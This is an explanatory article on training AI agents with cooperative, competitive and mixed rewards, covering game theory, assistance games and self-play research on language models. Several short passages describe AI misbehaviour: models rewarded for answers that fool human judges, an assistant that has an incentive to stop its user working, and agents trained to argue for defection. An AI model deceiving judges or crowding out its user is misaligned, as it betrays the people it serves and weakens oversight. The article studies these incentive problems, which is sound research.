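# Training AI agents on a mix of positive-sum and zero-sum incentives

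## Common interest, conflict and the mixture of the two

Training AI agents on a mix of positive-sum and zero-sum incentives is a proposal from multi-agent machine learning, the branch of AI research in which several programs learn while acting on one another. Whoever trains such programs must decide how to reward them. Programs that each receive the group's total reward form a team, while programs that each receive only what the others lose are rivals. Most dealings between people, firms or states fit neither pattern. For example, a buyer and a seller both want the sale to go through, but the buyer wants a low price and the seller a high one. The proposal is to train agents on all of these situations so that they learn to cooperate, to compete, and to tell which a situation calls for. Researchers disagree about whether this works better than training on teamwork alone or rivalry alone, and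 much of their disagreement rests on fairly simple game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

### How agents learn from reward

In this literature, an agent is a program that acts in an environment and learns from the results. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes the basic loop. The agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action. The environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that maps each state to an action or to a probability for each action. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and the algorithm changes its weights. Reinforcement learning repeats this loop many times to search for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over a whole episode, such as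 a game of chess, rather than at the next step.

When several agents share an environment, each agent's reward depends on what all of them do. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three settings by how the agents' rewards relate. In the cooperative setting, agents have a shared reward, meaning that they all receive the same reward or work to increase the average of their individual rewards. In the competitive setting, the rewards sum to zero at every step. The mixed setting places no restriction on how the rewards relate. "Co-player" is the neutral word for another agent or human in the game, whether partner or opponent.

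A shared reward makes learning hard because the whole team receives a single number, so an agent that did something useless gets the same credit as the teammate who did the work. Individual rewards give each agent a clearer signal about its own behaviour, but Du and colleagues point out that mixed games contain many poor equilibria, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour and all of them are worse off than they could be. In every setting, as one agent improves, the others face a different environment from the one they learned in.

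Agents usually train through self-play, against copies or past versions of themselves, so the difficulty rises as they improve. AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five, which plays the team battle game Dota 2, both learned through forms of self-play. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) states that the training population determines which opponents an agent learns to handle. Cross-play tests an agent by pairing it with co-players it did not train with. An agent can do very well with its own copies, which share its habits, but badly with unfamiliar co-players. The survey gives Overcooked, a video game in which players prepare dishes together in a cramped kitchen, as an example of a setting that distinguishes doing a joint task well from being compatible with people.

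### What the "sum" in zero-sum assumes

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) places games on a spectrum from pure common interest to pure conflict. In games of pure common interest, any rise in one player's payoff comes with a rise in everyone else's, while in games of pure conflict it comes with a fall for the others. Mixed-motive games cover the broad range in between. The textbook example of pure conflict is the two-player zero-sum game, in which the payoffs add up to zero in every outcome, so whatever one player gains the other loses.

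Adding players' payoffs together assumes that they are measured on a common scale. A payoff in game theory is a utility, a number that records how strongly a player prefers one outcome to another, and its unit and zero point are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale. *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, uses the game of matching pennies to illustrate the problem. Alice and Bob each name heads or tails; Alice wins if they match and Bob wins if they differ. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0, the payoffs always sum to 1. Subtracting a half from every score makes them sum to zero. If Alice's original scores are instead multiplied by 100, the total is 100 when she wins and 1 when Bob does, which is neither zero nor constant, but neither player has any reason to play differently. In all three versions, if each outcome is plotted with Alice's payoff on one axis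 and Bob's on the other, the points lie on a straight line that slopes downwards.

In *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2009) proved that a two-player game is equivalent to a zero-sum game if every change of strategies that helps one player hurts the other. Such a game becomes zero-sum after multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive constant and adding another constant, which leaves the players' preferences unchanged. A game can therefore be pure conflict even if its payoffs don't sum to zero as written.

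Statements about totals, however, do depend on the units. They are meaningful only if the players' payoffs can be compared on a common scale, and economists often use money for this. In AI training, the designer sets the rewards and can add them up, but whether a point of reward to one agent matters as much as a point to another, or to a person, is a separate judgement. Counting resources does not settle the comparison either. Theft moves property without creating any, but the thief and victim may value that property very differently. A positive-sum outcome also needs a baseline, and here the term means an outcome that raises the players' total payoff above what they would get without cooperating.

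Zero-sum payoffs imply pure conflict only when there are two players. Any two-player game can be made zero-sum by adding a bystander who loses whatever the other two gain in total. The original players still have the same reasons to cooperate, but their joint gains now come at the bystander's expense. For this reason, Dafoe and colleagues regard pure conflict as almost entirely limited to two-player games.

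### Two mixed-motive games

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example of a game in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Each player either cooperates or defects, without knowing what the other will do. Dafoe and colleagues use a version with the following payoffs, listed with the agent's first and the co-player's second.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
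|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Agent defects** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If the co-player cooperates, the agent gets 1.5 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. If the co-player defects, the agent gets 0 by defecting and −0.5 by cooperating. Defecting gives the agent half a point more in either case. The co-player faces the same choice, so both defect and get 0, although each could have had 1 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no player gains by switching alone. The total can also rise without both players gaining. When one player cooperates and the other defects, the total is 1, compared with 0 for mutual defection, so the outcome counts as positive-sum even though the cooperator loses half a point.

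In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, and either can catch a hare alone.

| Stag Hunt | Co-player hunts stag | Co-player hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent hunts stag** | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 |
| **Agent hunts hare** | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |

Neither player has a reason to cheat here, because the best response to a co-player who hunts stag is to hunt stag too. But a lone stag hunter loses 1.2, so hunting stag requires trust, and both hunting hare is also an equilibrium. If the agent thinks its co-player will hunt stag with probability p, hunting stag brings p − 1.2(1 − p) on average, while hunting hare always brings 0. Hunting stag is therefore better only if p is above 6/11, or about 55 per cent. An agent that has no idea what its co-player will do, and so sets p at one half, hunts hare.

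### Splitting a game into a common part and a conflict part

The pull in both directions can be made exact. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, write any two-player game as the sum of two simpler ones. In the common part, both players receive the average of their two payoffs. In the zero-sum part, each player receives half the difference between its own payoff and the other's. Adding the parts back together returns the original game, and there is only one way to make the split. Applied to the Prisoner's Dilemma above, it gives this:

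| Outcome | Original payoffs | Common part, to each | Zero-sum part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 |
| Agent cooperates, co-player defects | −0.5, 1.5 | 0.5 | −1, 1 |
| Agent defects, co-player cooperates | 1.5, −0.5 | 0.5 | 1, −1 |
| Both defect | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |

An agent that switches from cooperating to defecting loses 0.5 in the common part and gains 1 in the zero-sum part, whatever the co-player does. The dilemma arises because the gain is larger than the loss.

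The same split explains why the Stag Hunt is a different sort of problem. Its zero-sum part favours hare by 0.6 whatever the co-player does. In its common part, switching to hare lowers the payoff by 1.6 if the co-player hunts stag and raises it by 0.6 if the co-player hunts hare, so even two hunters who cared only about their average payoff would each have to guess what the other would do.

Kalai and Kalai wanted to work out what two parties should settle on if they can sign binding agreements and pay each other. In their example, two hot-dog vendors choose between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80. The first vendor earns $3 a customer and the second $1, and they divide the customers equally if they choose the same spot. Each does better at the beach whatever the other does, so both go there and earn $400 between them. They would earn $680 between them if the first vendor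 took the beach and the second took the airport. The proposed settlement adds the best result of the common part, $340 each, to the equilibrium result of the zero-sum part, in which the first vendor gains $100 at the second's expense. The first vendor therefore gets $440 and the second $240, which they achieve by having the first take the beach and pay the second $160 to take the airport. Without enforceable payments, the second vendor has no reason to stay at the airport.

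Kalai and Kalai write in a footnote to the longer paper, *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2011), that some people seem to have known of the split earlier, though they knew of no published version. Later work such as *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) builds on their work and on parallel results that separate common-interest from zero-sum components.

### How much an agent must care about the other's payoff

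A designer can vary the balance between the common and zero-sum parts by having an agent maximise its own payoff plus λ times the co-player's, where λ is the social weight. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) uses the same formula for altruism among people, but only with weights of zero and above. In terms of the two parts, the agent maximises (1 + λ) times the common part plus (1 − λ) times its zero-sum part. At λ = 1, the zero-sum part vanishes, leaving a shared reward. At λ = 0, both parts count equally and the agent maximises only its own payoff. At λ = −1, the common part vanishes and the agent maximises its own payoff minus the co-player's.

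In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting costs 0.5 in the common part and gains 1 in the zero-sum part. Cooperating is therefore the better move when

0.5 × (1 + λ) > 1 × (1 − λ), that is, when λ > 1/3.

In the original table, defecting earns the agent half a point and takes one and a half from the co-player, so an agent that values each of the co-player's points at more than a third of one of its own will not defect. This threshold is the same whether the co-player cooperates or defects, so an agent above it cooperates even with a co-player who always defects.

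That last feature is specific to this table. In other versions of the dilemma, the temptation to exploit a cooperator and the fear of being the lone cooperator differ in size. This gives two thresholds, and an agent whose weight falls between them has to consider what the other will do. Hashidate shows that when the fear is larger than the temptation, a cooperative and an uncooperative equilibrium can both exist under identical payoffs. The game is then closer to a Stag Hunt. The threshold of one third also assumes that the players' payoffs are comparable. Recording the co-player's payoffs in units a hundred times smaller would lower the threshold to 1/300 without changing anybody's situation.

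Other measures of the same thing are in use, and converting between them is easy. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, add a fraction of the group's total payoff to each player's payoff and find the smallest fraction that makes an outcome with the highest total an equilibrium. For the table above, that fraction is one half. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, calculate the largest share of their rewards that selfish players can keep, under a contract to pass on the rest, while cooperation remains their best choice. For the same table, that share is three quarters. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends the idea to games that unfold over many steps. There, n agents who each keep a 1/n share of their own reward again receive the team reward.

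These measures vary a great deal from game to game. In Apt and Schäfer's many-player Prisoner's Dilemma, the required fraction falls as players join, because each act of cooperation benefits more people. In their public goods game, where players pay into a pot that is multiplied and shared equally, the fraction rises as players join. In the tragedy of the commons, where everyone draws on a resource that overuse destroys, nothing short of fully shared reward makes the best total outcome an equilibrium. A modest amount of concern for others is enough in the textbook Prisoner's Dilemma, but that amount is a poor guide to what other games require.

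Full shared reward does not solve every problem either. In the Stag Hunt, both agents hunting hare remains an equilibrium even when the social weight λ is 1. Raising λ does make stag more attractive. An agent prefers stag when it thinks the chance of the other hunting stag is above 6/(11(1 + λ)), a threshold that falls from about 55 per cent at λ = 0 to about 27 per cent at λ = 1. This is consistent with an experimental result cited by Willis and colleagues, in which rewards tied to the group's average helped learning agents reach the better equilibrium in the game.

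### Pure conflict is rare, and AI research began there

Dafoe and colleagues use a taxonomy of the simplest games to illustrate how small a part of the range pure conflict occupies. These games have two players, two actions each, and outcomes that each player ranks from best to worst without ties. There are 144 such games, ignoring the labels on the actions. In only 6 of them, a little over 4 per cent, is one player's ranking the exact reverse of the other's. In another 6 the rankings are identical, and the remaining 132 are mixed. This is a count of logical possibilities and doesn't directly measure how often each game occurs in life. Dafoe and colleagues believe that pure conflict is rare there too, though they don't offer a measurement. Their belief seems right to the extent that people can usually walk away, make side deals or meet again.

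Research on learning agents nevertheless concentrated on the rare case of pure conflict. Its best-known successes came in backgammon, chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft. Researchers had good technical reasons to focus on two-player zero-sum games. In these games, guarding against the worst the opponent can do (minimax play) is also an equilibrium strategy. A computer can find this strategy efficiently for games of moderate size, and it guarantees a minimum expected payoff against any opponent. None of these properties holds in general for games that mix common interest and conflict.

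Dafoe and colleagues measured the tilt towards conflict by sorting multi-agent papers by keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" and counting how often each field cited each kind. In machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, around 10 to 15 per cent of multi-agent citations were to work on conflicting interests, against 2 per cent in economics papers and 4 per cent in other multi-agent research. Keywords are a rough proxy, as they acknowledge, and even the higher figure is a minority of citations. Still, the difference between the fields is too large to be easily explained by sorting errors.

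By 2020 the same authors saw reinforcement learning turning towards games of pure common interest, such as Overcooked and the card game Hanabi, in which players see everyone's hand except their own and win or lose together. Work on mixed-motive problems such as alliance politics and tax policy was also growing, but from a smaller base. *Mixed Motive Settings*, part of a curriculum from the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems, gives one reason to expect mixed-motive work to lag: companies already have commercial incentives to make agents work well as a team. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) finds that mixed-motive settings now exist mainly as tests, such as the Melting Pot suite, and recommends using them for training. It objects that shared reward removes the tension that makes cooperation a problem, since "cooperation is only interesting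 when defection pays". Shared reward does remove that tension from the Prisoner's Dilemma at λ = 1. The objection is weaker for the Stag Hunt, where two hunters with identical rewards can still both end up with a hare.

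## The view that agents should be trained to share a goal

Researchers who favour cooperative training want a shared reward because it removes the tension between players. Their main example is an AI assistant and its user. If the assistant wants only what its user wants, neither can gain at the other's expense, so they have nothing to bargain over and no reason to bluff. Dafoe and colleagues agree that a successfully aligned assistant and its user have a pure common interest, although they call this an edge case among problems of cooperation. It may still be the case that matters most to people building assistants.

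### An assistant and its user as a team

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into a game. A human and a robot act in the same environment and share a single reward, which depends on what the human wants. The human knows what that is, but the robot has to find out. The robot should learn to satisfy the human's desires without copying them. If it watches someone make coffee every morning, for example, it should learn to fetch coffee for that person, not to want coffee itself.

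Because both earn the same reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn. In one example, the human makes two office supplies, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that sees two staples will conclude that the human prefers staples and make 90 more, for a total of 46.92. If the human makes one of each, worth 1.00, and the robot infers that the human values them almost equally, the robot makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. More generally, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that doing a task as one would do it alone is not always the best way to teach it.

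A shared goal also makes the learning problem easier to state. When interests conflict, a designer has to decide which equilibrium counts as a solution and whose payoff matters more. With a single reward, the best pair of policies is the one with the highest expected reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that finding this pair for a human and a robot reduces to a decision problem for one agent that cannot see the part of the state containing the human's goal. That problem can still be very hard, but it is exponentially easier than the general team problem, in which every member has private observations. This result depends on the human and the robot being able to agree on their policies in advance. If several pairs are equally good, the two may follow policies from different pairs, a problem Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left for later work.

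Researchers now call these assistance games. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still uses the same structure, in which only the human knows the shared goal. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) applies a joint reward to teams of language models.

### Deception and hoarding

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) contrasts assistance games with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train language models. In RLHF, a model learns to give answers that human judges prefer. Judges can be fooled, so the model may be rewarded for an answer that only looks good. In an assistance game, fooling the user does not increase the reward, because the reward depends on the user's actual goal.

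Laidlaw and colleagues tested the approach in a version of the building game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a person build a house from a plan only the person can see. Both players gain a point for each correct block that either of them places or removes, and lose a point for each mistake. This shared reward mixed the human's results with the assistant's own, and an assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing. A problem that is easier to state with a shared reward may therefore still be hard to learn.

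The researchers also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. This helped slightly, but they warn that such an assistant may have an incentive to stop the human from building so that it can do the work itself. A shared reward removes that incentive because a correct block is worth the same no matter who places it.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, learns to predict the plan and the human's moves, then searches ahead for useful actions. People who built houses with it rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitating a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. This is good evidence that assistance games can work beyond toy problems, but weaker evidence about deception, because the study didn't test an RLHF-trained assistant and the assistants could only move around and change blocks. The training program also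 had access to the true plan. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues propose that a second model judge whether the assistant has completed the user's task, but this would still reward an assistant that fooled the judge.

### One cooperative agent in a Stag Hunt

The Stag Hunt supports a stronger claim, that caring about a co-player's payoff can benefit an agent even if the co-player is selfish. The claim rests on how sure an agent must be that its co-player will hunt stag before it does so too. A selfish agent must be about 55 per cent sure, but an agent with λ = 1 need only be about 27 per cent sure, because it also counts the 1.2 points that its co-player would lose by hunting alone.

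Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, modelled this for agents that learn. Each agent starts with a belief about how likely the other is to hunt stag, picks its best response, and adjusts the belief after seeing what the other does. If both beliefs start above the agents' thresholds, both agents hunt stag and become more confident. If both start below, both settle on hare. If only one starts above, the outcome depends on which agent switches first. If each starting belief is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the rounded chances are as follows.

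| Pair of agents | Sure to reach stag | Sure to settle on hare | Depends on how they learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 21% | 30% | 50% |
| One selfish, one with λ = 1 | 33% | 15% | 52% |
| Both with λ = 1 | 53% | 7% | 40% |

Changing one agent halves the chance of certain failure, and the changed agent benefits too, since it earns more from a stag than from a hare. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that in any two-player Stag Hunt, making either player care more about the other widens the range of beliefs that lead to stag. They also prove that stag becomes the only stable result if one agent cares enough about the other, but with the payoffs used here, that agent would have to ignore its own payoff altogether. In their experiments, agents cared about their co-player at most as much as about themselves, because an agent that cares more about its co-player may choose outcomes that are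 bad for both.

In the experiments' basic two-player game, one prosocial agent (λ = 1) worked almost as well as two. With five agents arranged in a star, where four played only with the one in the centre, making the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that everyone hunted stag. When all five played with one another, a single prosocial agent had little influence. In another game, where each player's payoff depended on the lowest effort anyone made, the group coordinated poorly even when all five were prosocial.

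Peysakhovich and Lerer also trained pairs of agents in small grid worlds. In one, a player could pick a young plant for one point or wait until it matured, when picking it gave both players two points. Making one agent prosocial helped here, because waiting is easy to learn when the partner waits. In another, a stag chased the nearest agent, and both agents had to step on it together to catch it. Early in training, when the agents moved randomly, the stag usually gored one of them alone. Even a prosocial agent therefore learned to keep away, and making only one of the pair prosocial helped little.

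All of this requires a co-player that can learn to hunt stag. Peysakhovich and Lerer conclude that an agent does better by playing selfishly if its partner doesn't adapt enough, and that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### One trained agent among untrained teammates

*You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one cooperative language model can change the behaviour of others. In the Red-Black Game it used, two teams of five agents play ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, the members of a team speak in turn and then vote on whether to cooperate. Each team gains 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Three of the rounds count three, five and ten times as much.

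The researchers first had a large model, Kimi-K2, write arguments for cooperation during 10,000 simulated games. They instructed it to respond to teammates, consider the welfare of both teams, and keep cooperating after a betrayal. They then filtered out arguments for retaliation and trained a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, to reproduce the rest. They call the resulting agent a seed.

In scenarios that the training had not included, teams of five untrained Qwen agents cooperated in 24.8 per cent of rounds. Replacing one agent with a seed raised this to 62.2 per cent, and a team of five seeds reached 95.6 per cent. The effect of a single seed varied a lot between scenarios. In a separate set of runs, it raised cooperation from 38 to 80 per cent in a scenario about sharing computer chips, but only from 32 to 36 per cent in one about tariffs.

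Part of the gain did not come from arguments for cooperation. When the seed could announce its vote but give no reasons, cooperation was 38 per cent. When Hsing and colleagues replaced the seed with an agent trained on general reasoning problems, cooperation was 41 per cent, more than two-fifths of the gain from 24.8 to 62.2 per cent. The effect of cooperative training is clearer when more agents have it, since teams made up entirely of general-reasoning agents cooperated only 31 per cent of the time. The prompts in the chip and tariff scenarios also told every agent to maximise the combined result of both sides. The seed was therefore arguing for a goal its teammates already had, which is probably easier than persuading agents with opposed instructions. Persuasion can also reduce cooperation, as when a seed trained to argue for defection cut it from 62 to 13 per cent among agents based on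 another model, Llama 3.1 8B.

Hsing and colleagues then moved the trained model, without further training, to Sugarscape, a simulation in which 100 agents gather and trade sugar and spice and starve if they run out of either. An agent can agree to a trade and then fail to deliver. The researchers tested a population of seeds and a separate population of untrained agents, and told all of them to maximise their own wealth. The seeds completed trades in 91.5 per cent of their encounters and the untrained agents in 21.6 per cent. Of the seeds, 85 per cent died of old age rather than hunger, compared with 13 per cent of the untrained agents.

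This is a striking transfer to a new environment, but the seeds traded only with each other. Mixed populations did less well. Without seeds, agents with neutral instructions completed 34.8 per cent of their trades with one another. The figure was no higher when seeds made up 20 or 40 per cent of the population, and rose only to 38.2 per cent when they made up half.

None of the co-players looked for ways to exploit the seed and changed its tactics to use them. Hsing and colleagues write in an appendix that the opposing team in their main experiments defected in every round. Such a team gains from the seed, because whenever the seed wins the vote, its own team loses 6 points instead of 3 and the defectors gain 6. But some of the results don't fit this description. Teams with three seeds that could not give reasons cooperated in half the rounds, and the combined score of both sides was 0. Against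 a team that always defects, a combined score of 0 is possible only if the other team always cooperates. The scores look more like those of two teams that cooperate about equally often. Either way, a fixed rule of defection is a much weaker test than an opponent that learns, and Hsing and colleagues list deception by adversarial agents as an open question.

### Where helpfulness stops resembling a shared reward

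Training a language model to be helpful resembles a shared reward because the model scores better when it pleases the person it serves. The resemblance is incomplete even with a single user, because RLHF rewards a person's judgement of an answer, which can differ from what the answer is worth to that person. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, RLHF also discourages clarifying questions because it usually rewards one reply at a time. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026) comes closer to a true team reward by having an annotator compare two complete attempts by a team of language models and training the whole team on that one judgement.

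The resemblance ends when the assistant deals with someone other than its user. An assistant negotiating a lease may share the tenant's goal completely and still be in a mixed-motive game with the landlord. Dafoe and colleagues call the relation between an assistant and its user vertical, because the user's wishes take priority. They call a relation horizontal when the wishes of all parties count. Training for helpfulness addresses the vertical relation but doesn't settle how much weight the assistant should give the landlord's payoff. An assistant that tried to please everyone it spoke to could serve its own user badly.

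### What the other players must be like

The case for shared reward is strongest when one designer trains all the agents, because the designer can give them the same goal and let them learn each other's habits. Otherwise, the co-players must already want much the same outcome, or at least respond to cooperation by cooperating. They must also interpret each other's actions correctly. A human who makes one staple and one paperclip as a signal gains nothing if the robot misses it. Laidlaw and colleagues found that simulated players that simply pursued the goal efficiently predicted real people's actions poorly, so they trained their assistant with a simulated player based partly on recordings of five people.

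A shared goal is also harder to define when an assistant serves several people. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that tries to maximise the sum of several people's payoffs. Each person may then have a reason to misrepresent their preferences so that the robot favours them, and impossibility theorems from voting theory suggest that this problem is hard to avoid. The paper examines a partial remedy in which people reveal their preferences through choices that affect their own payoffs, so they have to give up some payoff to mislead the robot.

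## The view that competition trains the better agent

Supporters of competitive training would train an agent against an opponent that gains whatever the agent loses. The opponent gets more reward by finding the agent's weaknesses, and the agent keeps losing until it fixes them. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* that agents that practise a cooperative game with copies of themselves avoid exposing each other's weaknesses, because doing so would lower their shared reward. The agents therefore still have those weaknesses when they play with a new partner.

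### A floor against any opponent

In two-player zero-sum games, competition also comes with a mathematical guarantee, which depends on minimax play, or choosing the strategy with the best worst case. Suppose Alice and Bob play matching pennies with uneven stakes. Alice wins 2 points from Bob if both show heads and 1 point if both show tails, while Bob wins 1 point from Alice if the coins differ. For each strategy she could use, Alice works out her average result against each of Bob's choices and takes the lower figure. She then picks the strategy for which that figure is highest.

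| Alice's strategy | If Bob shows heads | If Bob shows tails | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Always tails | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Heads half the time | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Heads two-fifths of the time | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If Alice shows heads more than two-fifths of the time, she does worse against tails, and if she shows it less often, she does worse against heads, so 0.2 a round is the highest average she can guarantee. If Bob also shows heads two-fifths of the time, he loses exactly 0.2 a round on average, whatever Alice does. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any finite two-player zero-sum game, the highest average one player can guarantee equals the lowest average the other can hold that player to.

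Equilibrium strategies in such games are also minimax strategies, so an agent that reaches equilibrium by playing itself can expect at least the same result against a stranger, as MacQueen and Wright (2023) explain in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*. But a minimax strategy may win less than one that exploits a predictable opponent. If Bob always shows heads, Alice could win 2 points a round by always showing heads too, but her minimax strategy still wins her only 0.2.

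The guarantee also applies only at the equilibrium, which self-play does not always reach. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), self-play provably converges in zero-sum games where both players see everything, such as chess, but it can cycle between strategies when players hide information, as in poker. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that repeatedly learns the best reply to its latest copy moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Algorithms that average over past play can avoid this.

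### An opponent that keeps pace

A beginner learns little from an opponent who always wins or always loses. In self-play, both sides improve together, so the difficulty rises with the player's skill. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to language models. One model plays both sides of three text games: tic-tac-toe, a three-card game called Kuhn poker, and a game of trading resources that the players value differently. The model writes out its reasoning before each move and receives a reward only at the end of the game, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the trading game, a trade can make both players' holdings more valuable, but one player still wins and the other loses.

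Moving first is often an advantage, so the researchers subtract the average result for each role in each game from the model's result. The model then learns from doing better or worse than usual in that role. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning, and its maths score fell from 35 to 12 per cent.

Liu and colleagues also trained a model at Kuhn poker against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The model's win rate rose from zero early in training to 62.5 per cent, but its average on eight reasoning benchmarks fell slightly, from 34.0 to 33.4. Self-play at the same game raised the average to 43.4. In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern. A model trained at Kuhn poker against a fixed expert scored zero in all five other games they tried, including a larger form of poker, while the self-play version could play all of them. Both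 results support the claim that a model learns more from an improving opponent than from a fixed one.

### How far the gains in reasoning go

After self-play on all three games, the base model in *SPIRAL*, Qwen3-4B-Base, averaged 44.5 on the reasoning benchmarks. When trained instead to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model, it averaged only 39.7. Both are large gains for training that contained no maths problems, but two models that had already had further training gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points from self-play. Training the base model directly on maths problems raised its average to 46.0. Adding self-play before the maths training raised it to 46.5, and adding it afterwards raised it to 47.9. Much of what models learn from the games therefore seems to overlap with what they learn from ordinary training.

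Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, tried to improve the method's results by adding more games. A language model wrote 26 new zero-sum games, and a second model independently implemented the same rules so that the researchers could reject any game whose two versions behaved differently. Changes to rules, board sizes and notation brought the collection to 336 variants. The researchers first trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate a larger model playing these games against itself, which raised Qwen's average score on 13 benchmarks from 45.5 to 62.5. With the amount of data held fixed, imitating play from a wider variety of games produced a higher score, 63.5 with 23 families of games compared with 59.1 with 4.

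Self-play then added 2.4 points, and between 0.3 and 2.8 across the study's four models, so most of the improvement came from copying a stronger model's reasoning. Imitating the stronger model on ordinary reasoning problems reached 60.8, and for one of the four models this beat training on games by 5.8 points. Both papers measure reasoning and skill at games, not whether the models also became less cooperative or picked up harmful habits such as deception.

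Yuan and colleagues come closer to testing cooperation. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi, and another copy on all three. They then had the models answer maths and science questions alone, in a debate between opposing sides, and in a system where agents work together. The table gives average scores over seven benchmarks.

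| Training | Alone | Debate | Working together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of these games | 60.74 | 72.45 | 79.14 |
| *SPIRAL* | 63.75 | 73.41 | 80.05 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 63.54 | 75.01 | 80.15 |
| Kuhn poker | 61.38 | 74.54 | 81.54 |
| Small Hanabi | 62.05 | 73.70 | 81.54 |
| All three games | 62.79 | 75.96 | 82.15 |

In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, competitive training did no visible damage to teamwork, as the poker-trained model matched the Hanabi-trained model in the cooperative system. They nonetheless conclude that competitive games build skill for debate and cooperative games build skill for working together. The differences are also small. One more correct answer on the 30-question AIME maths test moves the average by almost half a point, and the table has no error bars. Training on Hanabi improved the model's solo reasoning more than training on poker did, so practice at games may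 matter more than rivalry. The agents in the cooperative system shared the goal of finding the right answer and had no reason to defect, so even that system did not test cooperation under conflicting interests.

Liao, Tomlin and Klein varied the amount of conflict directly in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024). Two copies of GPT-3.5, now an old model, negotiated over how to divide books, hats and balls that each valued differently, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The researchers set the weight each copy placed on the other's score (λ) to 1, 0 or −1, and repeatedly trained the model on its more successful dialogues. Its average score with human partners rose from 4.6 to 11.6 at λ = 1 and from 0.8 to 4.9 at λ = 0. At λ = −1, the copies got better at reaching agreements with each other, but they played no better against GPT-4 and routinely failed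 to agree with people.

The rules partly explain this failure. When the reward is an agent's own points minus the other's, an agent that refuses every deal scores 0, and neither player can guarantee itself more because the other can also refuse. Refusal is therefore a minimax strategy, which an agent can play perfectly without learning to negotiate. The comparison is imperfect because winning dialogues were so rare at λ = −1 that the researchers also trained on agreements that scored zero.

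Skill at competition and willingness to cooperate may be largely separate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models from different companies play competitive games such as matching pennies similarly but differ 48-fold in cooperation. The study compares finished models, so it can't show how zero-sum training would change any one of them. But cooperation brings no benefit in a two-player zero-sum game, as *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) observes, so training on such games alone gives an agent no incentive to learn to cooperate.

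### Where the guarantee stops

In the Stag Hunt, a minimax agent hunts hare, because an agent that hunts stag alone loses 1.2 points. Two minimax agents therefore get 0 each, when they could have gotten 1 each by hunting stag together. Choosing at random doesn't help, because any chance of hunting stag means an expected loss against a hare hunter.

Planning for the worst, as a minimax agent does, makes sense in a two-player zero-sum game because the move that hurts the agent most is also the opponent's best move. But in the Stag Hunt, a co-player that leaves the agent to hunt the stag alone gets 0 when it could have had 1, so a minimax agent is guarding against a co-player that would give up a point to hurt it.

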